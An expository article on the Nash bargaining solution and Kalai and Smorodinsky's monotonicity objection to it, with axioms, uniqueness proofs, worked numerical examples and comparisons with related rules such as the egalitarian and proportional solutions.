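# The monotonicity objection to the Nash bargaining solution

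## Nash's bargaining problem and his solution

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule in game theory for how two people share the gains from cooperating. The mathematician John Nash published it in 1950. Given the agreements open to the two people and the outcome if they fail to agree, the rule picks the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. In 1975 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected that the rule is not monotonic, meaning that a player's payoff can fall when that player's prospects improve. They disputed one of the assumptions from which Nash had derived the rule.

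Nash did the work as an undergraduate at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, for an elective course in international economics. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, he did not yet know that game theory existed. He did by the time he published *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), where he measured the players' gains on the utility scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced in their 1944 book on game theory. He idealised the players by assuming that both are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes.

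### Utility

Money is a poor measure of what an agreement is worth to someone. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper would not. Instead of using money, von Neumann and Morgenstern built a scale from a person's choices among lotteries, which are prospects whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

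Suppose a couple, Ana and Ben, are deciding how to spend Sunday. They can go to the park, the cinema or a museum, and if they cannot agree, each stays home alone. Ana likes the park best, then the cinema, then the museum, then home. We can set her utility for home at 0 and for the park at 8; any other two numbers would do, as long as the park's is higher. To find her utility for the cinema, we compare it with a lottery that gives her the park with probability p and home otherwise. She prefers the lottery when p is close to 1 and the cinema when p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 3/4, her utility for the cinema is 3/4 × 8 = 6. If she is indifferent between the museum and the lottery at p = 1/4, her utility for the museum is 2.

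Ben likes the museum best. On his scale, the museum is worth 6 and home is again worth 0. If he is indifferent between the cinema and a 5/6 chance of the museum, and between the park and a 1/3 chance of the museum, then the cinema is worth 5 to him and the park 2.

Such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C (transitivity). For any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is as good as it (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order (independence). The person then always prefers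 the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, where converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Ratios of differences are still meaningful. For Ana, the step from museum to cinema (4 units) is twice the step from cinema to park (2 units), and it would still be twice as large with a different zero and unit. The numbers can't be compared between people, since nothing in the construction makes Ana's 6 equal to Ben's 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, part of its *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, likens treating them as equal to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving.

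### The set of possible agreements

Each agreement is now a point in a plane, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. The park is (8, 2), the cinema (6, 5) and the museum (2, 6). Staying at home, which economists call the disagreement point, is (0, 0). Economists can always put this point at the origin because the zero on each player's utility scale is arbitrary.

Ana and Ben can also agree to let chance decide. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who toss a coin between the park and the movies, or let Sunday's weather settle it. A fair coin toss between park and cinema has an expected utility of 7 for Ana and 3.5 for Ben, which is the point halfway between the two outings. Other odds give the other points on the same straight line. So whenever two points are possible, everything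 on the line between them is possible too, which is what mathematicians mean when they call a set convex. (Agreements that the players cannot mix by lottery need a separate treatment.)

Plotted on a graph, the Sunday problem is a four-sided figure with corners at the origin, the park, the cinema and the museum. The edge from the origin to the park rises gently to the right. From the park, the boundary runs up and to the left, steeply to the cinema and then more gently to the museum. A coin toss between park and museum falls inside the figure at (5, 4), and both players would rather go to the cinema. The frontier, the set of agreements at which neither player can gain without the other losing, is the bent line from park to cinema to museum.

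A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs the players can reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they don't agree. Nash assumed that the set is convex, that it is closed and bounded (so that a best point exists), and that some agreement makes both players better off than disagreement. Kıbrıs and many others also assume that players can throw utility away, which adds the points below and to the left of the frontier without moving the frontier.

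As Kıbrıs notes, two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as one problem, even if they differ in substance. Theorists call this assumption welfarism, and it has critics.

### Nash's four axioms

A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one possible agreement to every bargaining problem. One can read it as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as a recommendation that an arbitrator might make. Kıbrıs attributes the predictive reading to Nash, though Nash also described his solution as a fair bargain.

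Nash wrote down properties that a solution ought to have and asked which rules have all of them, rather than modelling offers and counter-offers. The 1950 paper has three numbered conditions on the solution, because Nash had already built the freedom to rescale into his account of utility. Later writers, such as Roth (1977) in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, state this freedom as a fourth condition.

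Pareto optimality requires the chosen agreement to lie on the frontier. Ana and Ben do not settle for the coin toss between park and museum when both prefer the cinema. Nash's own version is slightly weaker, since it excludes only agreements that the players could replace with one better for both, which is enough for his proof.

Under the symmetry condition, both players get the same utility if (b, a) is a possible pair of utilities whenever (a, b) is. Nash took this condition to express the players' equal bargaining skill.

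Scale invariance requires that changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility not change which agreement the players choose. If all of Ben's utilities double, the cinema is worth 10 to him instead of 5, but his preferences have not changed, so the couple should still spend Sunday in the same place.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the players still choose it. If Ana and Ben have settled on the cinema and then learn that the museum is shut, they should still go to the cinema. Nash explained that if two rational people would consider an agreement fair when choosing from a large set, they should also be willing to promise each other not to look outside a smaller set that contains it. They would then face the same problem as if only the smaller set were available, so they should choose the same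 agreement. Most of the controversy over Nash's solution has been about this axiom.

Nash proved that exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. When the disagreement point is the origin, the solution is the agreement (x, y) with x, y ≥ 0 that maximises xy. For any other disagreement point (d₁, d₂), it maximises (x − d₁)(y − d₂). The product is 16 at the park, 30 at the cinema and 12 at the museum, and no lottery among them reaches 30, so Ana and Ben go to the cinema.

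Nash illustrated his solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, who own several objects between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. In the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The two utility scales are not comparable, so Bill's larger number does not mean he did better. Kuhn took the choice of objects as evidence that a teenager wrote the paper, and recalled that neither colleagues nor the journal's editor could get Nash to change them.

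The rule works the same way when the possible agreements form a continuum. Kıbrıs considers the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff t between 0 and 1, with utility 1 − t for the Union and t for the candidate. The product (1 − t)t is largest at t = 1/2. If the Union's utility is doubled, the tariff stays at 1/2, as scale invariance requires. But if the candidate's utility is √t, which makes it averse to risk, the tariff falls to 1/3, in the Union's favour. Scale invariance does not apply to this change because it alters the candidate's preferences, not just the units of its utility.

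### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The product rule satisfies the axioms. If one agreement is better than another for one player and no worse for the other, its product is higher (as long as both players gain something), so the maximum lies on the frontier. Changing the unit of a player's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so their order stays the same. An agreement with the highest product in a large set also has the highest product in any smaller set that contains it.

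The proof of symmetry also requires the maximum to be unique. Suppose that two different points, (a, b) and (c, d), both had the highest product m. The point halfway between them can be reached by lottery, and its product is (2m + ad + bc)/4. The numbers ad and bc multiply to m², and they could be equal only if the two points were the same. Since the sum of two different positive numbers is larger than twice the square root of their product, ad + bc is more than 2m. The halfway point therefore has a product above m, which contradicts the assumption that m is the highest. In a symmetric problem, if (a, b) is the maximum, so is (b, a), and uniqueness means that a must equal b.

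The harder half of the proof is showing that any rule satisfying the four axioms must select the product-maximising agreement, N, in every bargaining problem. Demuynck (2025), in *Bargaining Solutions*, gives a version of Nash's argument that uses only a triangle.

The first step is to rescale the problem by dividing each player's utilities by what that player gets at N. This moves N to (1, 1), which still has the highest product because every product has been divided by the same number. By scale invariance, if the rule picks (1, 1) in the rescaled problem, it picks N in the original one. In the Sunday problem, dividing Ana's numbers by 6 and Ben's by 5 turns the cinema into (1, 1), the park into (4/3, 2/5) and the museum into (1/3, 6/5).

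Next, no point of the rescaled set lies above the line x + y = 2. Suppose one did, with x + y greater than 2. The players could then agree on a lottery that yields this point with a small probability ε and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected utilities would be

1 + ε(x + y − 2) + ε²(x − 1)(y − 1).

The middle term is positive. The last term may be negative, but it shrinks with the square of ε, so for a small enough ε the whole expression is greater than 1. This is impossible because 1 is the highest product in the set. For example, suppose Ana and Ben had a fourth option worth (12, 2.5) in their original units. Its product is 30, the same as the cinema's, but after rescaling it becomes (2, 1/2), which is above the line. A coin toss between it and the cinema is worth (9, 3.75), with a product of 33.75, so the cinema would not have been the maximum. With the actual three options,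 the rescaled sums are about 1.73 for the park, 2 for the cinema and 1.53 for the museum.

The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) has its long side on the line x + y = 2, so it contains the whole rescaled set. Demuynck leaves out agreements that give a player less than zero, since that player would refuse them. Nash kept them in, so he used a large tilted square with one side on the line. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1, Lecture 9*, scales N to (1/2, 1/2), draws the line x + y = 1, and encloses the set in a rectangle.

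The triangle is itself a bargaining problem, so the rule must assign it a solution. The triangle is symmetric, so the two players get equal utilities. Pareto optimality requires the solution to lie on the long side, and (1, 1) is the only point there with equal utilities.

The rescaled set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by IIA the rule must pick (1, 1) from it too. Undoing the rescaling shows that the rule picks N from the original set, which completes the proof.

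Not all the axioms are equally necessary. Kıbrıs reports that dropping symmetry gives a family of rules that maximise x^p · y^(1−p), where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that represents player 1's bargaining power. Roth showed that Pareto optimality can be replaced by the assumption that both players end up with more than they would get from disagreement. Suppose a rule picked a point z below the frontier. One could then shrink the whole set along one or both axes until some better point landed on z. Since players are assumed to be able to throw utility away, the shrunken set lies inside the original, so by IIA the rule must still pick z. But by scale invariance it must pick the shrunken image of z, which is a different point.

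### Fixed threats and the ideal point

In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), neither player can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the outcome of failing to agree is fixed from the start. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the players choose what to threaten each other with, so that the disagreement point depends on their decisions. A 1950 RAND paper by Nash with the same title had already described two ways of arriving at a solution, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation as a game. The dispute over monotonicity concerns only the problem with a fixed disagreement point.

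Kalai and Smorodinsky's rival rule also uses the ideal point of a bargaining problem, which is the pair formed by each player's highest utility, leaving out agreements that the other player would refuse. Kıbrıs calls these two numbers the players' aspiration payoffs. For Ana and Ben the ideal point is (8, 6), because Ana's best outcome is the park, worth 8 to her, and Ben's is the museum, worth 6 to him. The ideal point is usually not a possible agreement, and here no Sunday gives Ana 8 and Ben 6 at once. At the cinema Ana gets three quarters of her best possible gain and Ben gets five sixths of his. Nash's rule takes no account of these fractions. If the park became worth 8.5 to Ana and nothing else changed, the ideal point would move to (8.5, 6), but the couple would still go to the cinema under Nash's rule.

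## The Kalai-Smorodinsky counterexample and the case for monotonicity

Criticism of IIA is older than the monotonicity objection. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, trace it to a 1957 book on game theory by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Luce and Raiffa set out the critics' argument with two bargaining problems that differ only in the highest payoff player 2 could get.

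In game A, the players can reach any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 100). The payoffs are sums of money, both players value money in proportion to its amount, and neither gets anything without an agreement. On the frontier, player 2 gets 100 − 10x when player 1 gets x. The product x(100 − 10x) is highest at x = 5, so the Nash solution is (5, 50). Game B removes the agreements that give player 2 more than 50. Since (5, 50) is still available, it must also be the solution to game B under IIA.

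Player 2 now gets the most that game B allows, while player 1 still gets only half of 10. Critics found this hard to accept because the cut reduced only player 2's possibilities, and they saw no reason why the compromise should not move against player 2 as well. Conversely, if the players have agreed on a division in game B and then learn that they are really in game A, player 2 can reasonably ask for more.

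Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that, unlike Nash's, responds to the cut. It picks the highest agreement at which both players get the same fraction of their best possible gain. In game A the best possible gains are 10 and 100, and half of each gives (5, 50), the same as Nash's rule. In game B they are 10 and 50, the fraction rises to two thirds, and the agreement moves to about (6.67, 33.3).

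By 1957 Luce and Raiffa no longer believed the critics' argument, at least for bargaining problems. Even if the argument is right, the fault is mild, because player 2's payoff stays at 50 when player 2's prospects improve from game B to game A. Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 example is more troubling, because player 2's payoff falls even though player 2's prospects improve.

### Better prospects and a smaller payoff

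Kalai and Smorodinsky compared two problems, S₁ and S₂, both with the disagreement point (0, 0). S₁ is the convex hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 3/4), which means those four points and everything the players can reach by lotteries among them. S₂ is the convex hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.7). Each player's best possible utility is 1 in both problems, so the ideal point is (1, 1) in both. Writing x for player 1's utility and y for player 2's, the frontiers are:

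- S₁: y = 1 − x/3 for x from 0 to 3/4, then y = 3 − 3x for x from 3/4 to 1
- S₂: y = 1 − 0.3x for x from 0 to 1

When x is 0, player 2 can get 1 in either problem. At every positive x, player 2 can get more in S₂. The difference is x/30 up to x = 3/4 and 2.7x − 2 beyond that, growing from 0.025 at x = 3/4 to 0.7 at x = 1.

The Nash solution of S₁ is the point on the frontier that maximizes the product xy. On the first stretch of the frontier, the product is x(1 − x/3), which rises up to x = 3/4. On the second, it is 3x(1 − x), which falls from there to x = 1. The maximum is therefore at the corner (0.75, 0.75), where the product is 0.5625. In S₂ the product is x(1 − 0.3x). Its slope, 1 − 0.6x, is still 0.4 at x = 1, so the product rises until the frontier ends at (1, 0.7), which is the Nash solution of S₂.

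Under the Nash solution, player 1's payoff rises from 0.75 in S₁ to 1 in S₂, while player 2's falls from 0.75 to 0.70, although S₂ is the better problem for player 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky (KS) rule gives each player 0.75 in S₁. In S₂ the players' best possible gains are again equal, so the rule gives them equal payoffs. Solving x = 1 − 0.3x gives each player 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

Nash's solution can make a player worse off even when only part of the frontier improves. Kapeller and Steinerberger give a pair of problems in which Nash's outcome moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). These numbers result if the first problem is the convex hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7), and the second is the convex hull of the same points and (0.8, 0.65). The most player 2 can get is unchanged when player 1 gets 0.7 or less, and is higher when player 1 gets between 0.7 and 1. The product of the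 players' utilities is 0.52 at the new point and 0.49 at the old one, so Nash's solution moves to the new point and player 2 loses 0.05. The KS solution stays at (0.7, 0.7).

None of this violates IIA, even though S₁ lies inside S₂. The axiom applies only when the agreement chosen from the larger set is also possible in the smaller one. Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7) from S₂, but that agreement is impossible in S₁, where player 2 gets nothing if player 1 gets 1.

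Nash's four axioms nevertheless imply that player 2 gets less in S₂ than in S₁. S₁ is symmetric, so Pareto optimality and symmetry give (0.75, 0.75). S₂ lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1.4). A change of units makes that triangle symmetric, so the three axioms other than IIA select the midpoint of its long side, (1, 0.7). S₂ still contains that point, so by IIA it is also the solution to S₂. Cutting the triangle down to S₂ removes every agreement that would give player 1 more than 1, but player 1's payoff stays the same, as player 2's did in game B.

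### The same example with three outings

The example does not need lotteries. Suppose Ana (player 1) and Ben (player 2) are choosing among three outings and refuse to leave the choice to chance. Each assigns a utility of 0 to staying at home and 1 to their favourite outing. Ben's favourite is a concert, which Ana likes no better than staying at home, so its utilities are (0, 1). Ana's favourite is a football match, which Ben likes no better than staying at home, so its utilities are (1, 0). A day at the lake gives (3/4, 3/4). The products of the utilities are 0 for the concert, 0 for the match and 0.5625 for the lake, so Nash's rule selects the lake.

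Then Ben hears that an old friend will be at the match, which raises its value to him to 0.7. His values for the concert and the lake stay the same, as do all of Ana's values. The product of their values for the match is now 0.7, so Nash's rule selects it. Ben ends up with 0.70 instead of 0.75, even though the only change was that one outing became better for him.

### Individual monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced IIA with an axiom that rules out such cases. For a bargaining problem S, let b₁(S) be the highest utility that player 1 can get, counting only agreements that neither player would refuse. Let g(S, x) be the highest utility that player 2 can get when player 1 gets at least x. The axiom, now known as individual monotonicity, compares two problems S and T with the same disagreement point:

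If b₁(S) = b₁(T) and g(S, x) ≤ g(T, x) for every x from 0 to b₁(S), then player 2's payoff in T is at least as high as in S.

The same holds with the players exchanged. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, writes all the comparisons with "at most" signs, so the axiom forbids a loss but does not require a gain. Nash's rule therefore satisfies the axiom in games A and B, where player 2 gets 50 in each, but violates it in S₁ and S₂.

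The axiom applies only when player 1's best possible utility stays the same, which makes it much weaker than it may seem. Without this condition, it would require that nobody lose whenever the set of agreements grows, and the KS rule does not meet that requirement either.

### The KS solution

The KS solution is the highest possible agreement on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. At every point on this line, the two players get equal fractions of their best possible gains. Kıbrıs instead describes the solution as the agreement that makes the smaller of the two fractions as large as possible. This version can be applied to Ana and Ben's menu without lotteries. The smaller fraction is 0.75 at the lake and 0.7 at the improved match, so the couple still go to the lake.

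In the first Sunday problem, the line to the ideal point (8, 6) crosses the frontier between the cinema and the park at about (6.22, 4.67), where Ana and Ben each get 7/9 of their best possible gain. They can reach this point with a lottery that gives the cinema probability 8/9 and the park probability 1/9. Under Nash's rule, they go to the cinema for certain.

If the park becomes worth 8.5 to Ana, the ideal point moves to (8.5, 6) and the KS solution moves to about (6.40, 4.52). Ana's payoff rises because the most she could get has risen.

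Kıbrıs also applies the KS rule to the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. When the candidate is risk-averse, with utility √t, the KS rule gives a tariff of about 0.38 and a utility of about 0.62 to each side, while Nash's rule gives a tariff of 1/3. The candidate's risk aversion therefore hurts it less under the KS rule. According to Kıbrıs, under both rules a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent.

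### Why only the KS rule satisfies the four axioms

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that exactly one rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. The first half of the proof shows that the KS rule satisfies all four. In a symmetric problem the two coordinates of the ideal point are equal, so the line to it is the diagonal and the players get equal utilities. Changing the unit of a player's utility stretches the set, the ideal point and the line together, so the rule still picks the same agreement.

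To prove Pareto optimality, let z be the highest possible point on the line, and suppose that some agreement w gives player 1 more than z does and player 2 no less. Player 2 cannot be getting their best possible utility at z, because z would then be the ideal point and player 1 could not do better. So mixing w with a small chance of player 2's favourite agreement gives both players more than z. Since they can throw utility away, they can reach a point further up the line than z, which contradicts the choice of z. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

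To see that the KS rule satisfies individual monotonicity, suppose that a problem S changes to T in player 2's favour while player 1's best possible utility stays the same. If player 1's payoff under the rule does not fall, then neither does the fraction of their best possible utility that both players receive. Player 2's best possible utility has not fallen either, so player 2 gets at least as much as before. If player 1's payoff falls from x to x′, then player 2 gets g(T, x′), the most that T allows when player 1 gets x′, because the solution is on the frontier. This is at least g(S, x′) because the change favours player 2. And g(S, x′) is at least g(S, x), player 2's payoff in S, because player 2 can do no worse when player 1 demands less.

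The second half of the proof shows that any rule with the four properties must pick the same agreement as the KS rule. Kıbrıs gives a short version.

Scale invariance lets us divide each player's utilities in any problem S by that player's best possible utility, so that the ideal point becomes (1, 1). The KS solution is then some point (k, k). Let T be the kite-shaped set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k). T lies inside S because each player can get 1 in some agreement, the players can throw utility away, and they can use lotteries.

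T is symmetric, and (k, k) is the only point on its frontier where the players get equal utilities, so Pareto optimality and symmetry require the rule to pick (k, k) from T. Each player's best possible utility is 1 in both S and T, and S contains T, so each player can get at least as much in S as in T at every utility level of the other. By individual monotonicity, player 2 must get at least k in S. The same axiom with the players exchanged requires player 1 to get at least k too. Since (k, k) is on the frontier of S, no other agreement gives both players at least k, so the rule must pick (k, k) from S. Undoing the change of units completes the proof.

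S₁ is one of these kites, with k = 3/4. Nash's proof encloses the problem in a larger symmetric set and uses IIA to carry that set's solution over to the problem, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof starts from a smaller symmetric set inside the problem and uses monotonicity to extend its solution to the whole problem.

The proof uses individual monotonicity only for sets with the same ideal point. Kıbrıs credits Roth with observing that a weaker axiom is therefore enough. It requires that neither player lose when the feasible set expands but both players' best possible utilities stay the same. Nash's rule also violates this axiom, because S₁ and S₂ have the same ideal point.

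Together, the two uniqueness theorems show that no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, IIA and individual monotonicity. In S₂, the first four require that player 2 get 0.7, and the last requires at least 0.75. Rachmilevitch calls reconciling IIA with monotonicity a serious challenge, and notes that one possible response is to give up one of the three axioms the two theorems share.

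The KS solution satisfies a weaker form of IIA. It violates the full axiom between games A and B because the cut lowers player 2's best possible utility from 100 to 50. If a cut leaves the ideal point unchanged and the chosen agreement available, the line does not move, so the solution stays the same. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends the KS solution to more than two players using a version of IIA that applies only when the ideal point is unchanged. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) likewise imposes a weaker IIA, because the Nash and KS solutions both satisfy it.

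### Rules between Nash's and the KS rule

Rachmilevitch describes a family of rules, due to Joel Sobel, that contains both solutions. Rescale a problem so that the ideal point is (1, 1), fix a number a no greater than 1, and choose the agreement with the highest value of

(½xᵃ + ½yᵃ)^(1/a).

This expression is a kind of average of the players' fractions. With a = 1 it is the ordinary average, and the resulting rule is the relative utilitarian solution, for which *Rational Bargaining* provides axioms. As a approaches 0 it becomes the square root of the product, which gives Nash's rule. As a goes to minus infinity it approaches the smaller of the two fractions, which gives the KS rule. Lower values of a put more weight on the player who is further from their best outcome.

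All these rules choose (0.75, 0.75) in S₁. In S₂, player 2 gets less than 0.75 whenever a is above roughly −10.4, so the loss is not specific to multiplying the two gains. The loss does not occur in this example for lower values of a, but by the uniqueness theorem a similar loss must occur in some other problem.

Two rules are associated with Raiffa. Kıbrıs credits the KS rule partly to a 1953 paper by Raiffa, and Imai notes that it is also called Raiffa's solution. But *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* treats the Raiffa solution, which it dates to 1951, as a different rule. Raiffa also devised a step-by-step procedure in which the players start from disagreement and each proposes the agreement that is best for them while leaving the other no worse off. They move to the midpoint of the two proposals and repeat this until they reach the frontier.

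In S₁ this procedure leads to (0.75, 0.75). In S₂ the players move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.675) and (0.875, 0.725), and reach the frontier at about (0.896, 0.731). Player 2 again gets less than in S₁, although the loss is smaller than under Nash's rule. The procedure satisfies the three shared axioms, so it cannot satisfy individual monotonicity in every problem.

### The case for the axiom

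One argument for individual monotonicity, from Kalai and Smorodinsky, is that player 2 has good reason to demand more in S₂ than in S₁. Whatever player 1 gets, at least as much is left for player 2 in S₂ as in S₁, and usually more. Player 1 cannot reply that their own prospects have improved too, since the most they can get is 1 in both problems. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to cooperation between agents in a very large universe, presents this as a point about fairness, namely that someone with better options should do better in the bargaining. The economists Chen and Maskin proposed a related requirement for bargaining over production, that the bargainers should gain from an improvement in technology.

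Kalai and Smorodinsky described their axioms as being about how players behave, so the argument is also a prediction that people whose prospects improve will press for more. On this reading, a theory in which they settle for less is incomplete. Defenders of Nash's solution dispute this, arguing that player 2 also has more to lose in S₂ if the talks fail.

The other argument concerns incentives. If Ana and Ben follow Nash's rule, Ben does better when his friend stays away from the match. Nash assumed that the players fully know each other's tastes, so within his theory Ben cannot keep the friend a secret. But Ben can phone the friend before the bargaining starts and ask him not to come. If an arbitrator uses Nash's rule and has to rely on what the couple tell him, Ben has a reason not to mention the friend.

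The loss can be larger than in the 1975 example. Suppose that the match is worth 1 to Ana and v to Ben, that the concert and the lake stay as they were, and that the couple are again willing to use lotteries. Their payoffs then depend on v as follows:

| Value of the match to Ben (v) | Nash: Ana | Nash: Ben | KS: each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
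| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |

Under Nash's rule, the couple go to the lake as long as v is at most 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.6 they choose a lottery between the lake and the match, with the match becoming more likely as v rises, and Ben's payoff falls to 1.5(1 − v). From 0.6 on they go to the match for certain and Ben gets v. He is worse off than he was at the start for every v between 0.5 and 0.75. At v = 0.6 he would gain 0.15 by calling off his friend, and Ana would lose a quarter of her best possible gain.

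Ana has an equally odd incentive to invite Ben's friend to the match herself, because doing so raises her payoff from 0.75 to 1 but leaves Ben worse off. Under the KS rule, Ben's payoff never falls as v rises, so he has no reason to discourage his friend from coming.

The amount a player can lose in this way is limited. Rachmilevitch cites a proof by Sobel that Nash's rule always gives each player at least half of their best possible gain. When a player's prospects improve as the axiom describes, their best possible gain does not fall, so their payoff can drop by at most half of that gain.

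Individual monotonicity does not remove every reason to mislead an arbitrator either. Kıbrıs points out that under the KS rule, as under Nash's, a player can gain by pretending to be less averse to risk. Monotonicity also no longer protects a player against losses when the other player's best possible utility rises. When the park became worth 8.5 to Ana in the first Sunday problem, Ben's KS payoff fell from 4.67 to 4.52, although the couple still had all their earlier possibilities.

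## The stronger demand that nobody lose when the options grow

Individual monotonicity protects a player only when the other player's best possible utility stays the same. Kalai dropped that condition in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Under his axiom, now known as strong monotonicity, neither player may end up with less when the set of possible agreements grows in any way.

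The KS rule violates this axiom. Suppose Ana and Ben's favourite outing is a day at the lake, worth 1 to each. Since they can throw utility away, the possible agreements fill the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Both Nash's rule and the KS rule pick (1, 1). Then Ana hears of a sailing trip worth 2 to her and 0 to Ben. With lotteries, the set becomes the convex hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

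The ideal point moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The line to it, y = x/2, meets the new edge, x + y = 2, at (4/3, 2/3). The couple therefore hold a lottery that gives the lake probability 2/3 and the sailing trip probability 1/3, and Ben loses a third of his payoff. Under Nash's rule they still go to the lake, because the product of their payoffs on the new edge, x(2 − x), is highest at x = 1.

Individual monotonicity allows Ben's loss because Ana's best possible utility has doubled. But Ben can make the same complaint that Kalai and Smorodinsky made on player 2's behalf in 1975, since he can get at least as much as before at every utility level for Ana. He also has a reason to keep Ana from hearing about the trip, just as Nash's rule gave him a reason to keep his friend away from the match. S₁ and S₂ show that Nash's rule violates strong monotonicity too.

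### The clash with scale invariance

No rule can be weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and strongly monotonic all at once. Weak Pareto optimality means that no other agreement is better for both players, and scale invariance means that the rule treats utility scales as arbitrary. The proof uses only two sets.

The smaller set consists of the points with x and y at least 0 for which x/2 + y and x + y/2 are both at most 1. It is a kite with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). The kite is symmetric, so the rule must give both players the same utility, and weak Pareto optimality leaves only (2/3, 2/3).

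The larger set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). It contains the kite because it keeps the first inequality and drops the second. Halving player 1's utilities turns it into a symmetric triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rule must pick (1/2, 1/2) from this triangle, so by scale invariance it picks (1, 1/2) from the original one. Player 2's utility has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2 even though the set has grown.

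This result covers Nash's rule, the KS rule and Raiffa's step-by-step procedure. The proof does not use IIA or individual monotonicity, so taking either side in the 1975 dispute does not avoid the result.

Each of the other conditions is necessary for the result. Without symmetry, one player could be a dictator who always gets their best possible utility while the other gets the disagreement payoff. Kıbrıs notes that this rule is both scale invariant and strongly monotonic. Without weak Pareto optimality, the players could toss a coin to choose the dictator. Each then expects half of their best possible gain, which can't fall when the set grows. But in the kite, each player expects only 1/2 when both could have had 2/3.

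Strong monotonicity and scale invariance can also be combined by adding detail to the bargaining problem. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* does this in a model where the outcome of failed talks depends on who walks out. Each player then has two disagreement payoffs, and the difference between them can serve as a unit for measuring that player's utility. Kalai instead kept Nash's simpler problem and gave up scale invariance.

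### Proportional solutions

A proportional solution fixes a ratio between the players' gains in advance and picks the highest agreement with that ratio. If the ratio is 2 to 1, the solution is the point where the line from (0, 0) through (2, 1) reaches the edge of the set. A ratio of 1 to 1 gives the egalitarian solution.

These rules are strongly monotonic because the line does not depend on the set. When the set grows, every possible point on the line stays possible, so the players end up at the same point or further out. The KS rule also follows a line, but adding the sailing trip tilted that line towards Ana. Under the egalitarian solution, Ana and Ben get (1, 1) with or without the trip.

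The egalitarian solution is the only rule that is weakly Pareto optimal, symmetric, strongly monotonic and independent of where the players put the zeros of their utility scales. Kıbrıs's proof uses a square where the similar proof for the KS rule uses a kite. Let (k, k) be the highest agreement with equal gains in a set S. Because the players can throw utility away, S contains the square with corners (0, 0), (k, 0), (0, k) and (k, k). Symmetry and weak Pareto optimality require the rule to pick (k, k) from the square, and strong monotonicity then requires it to give each player at least k in S. If (k, k) is on the frontier of S, no other agreement gives both players at least k, so the rule must pick (k, k).

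The remaining case is that (k, k) lies on a flat edge of S, where one player, say player 1, could get more without player 2 getting less. Suppose we add the point (k + δ, k + δ) to S, with δ > 0, along with the lotteries it makes possible. The new point is on the frontier of the enlarged set, so the rule must pick it there. By strong monotonicity, player 1 gets at most k + δ in S. Since δ can be as small as we like, player 1 gets exactly k.

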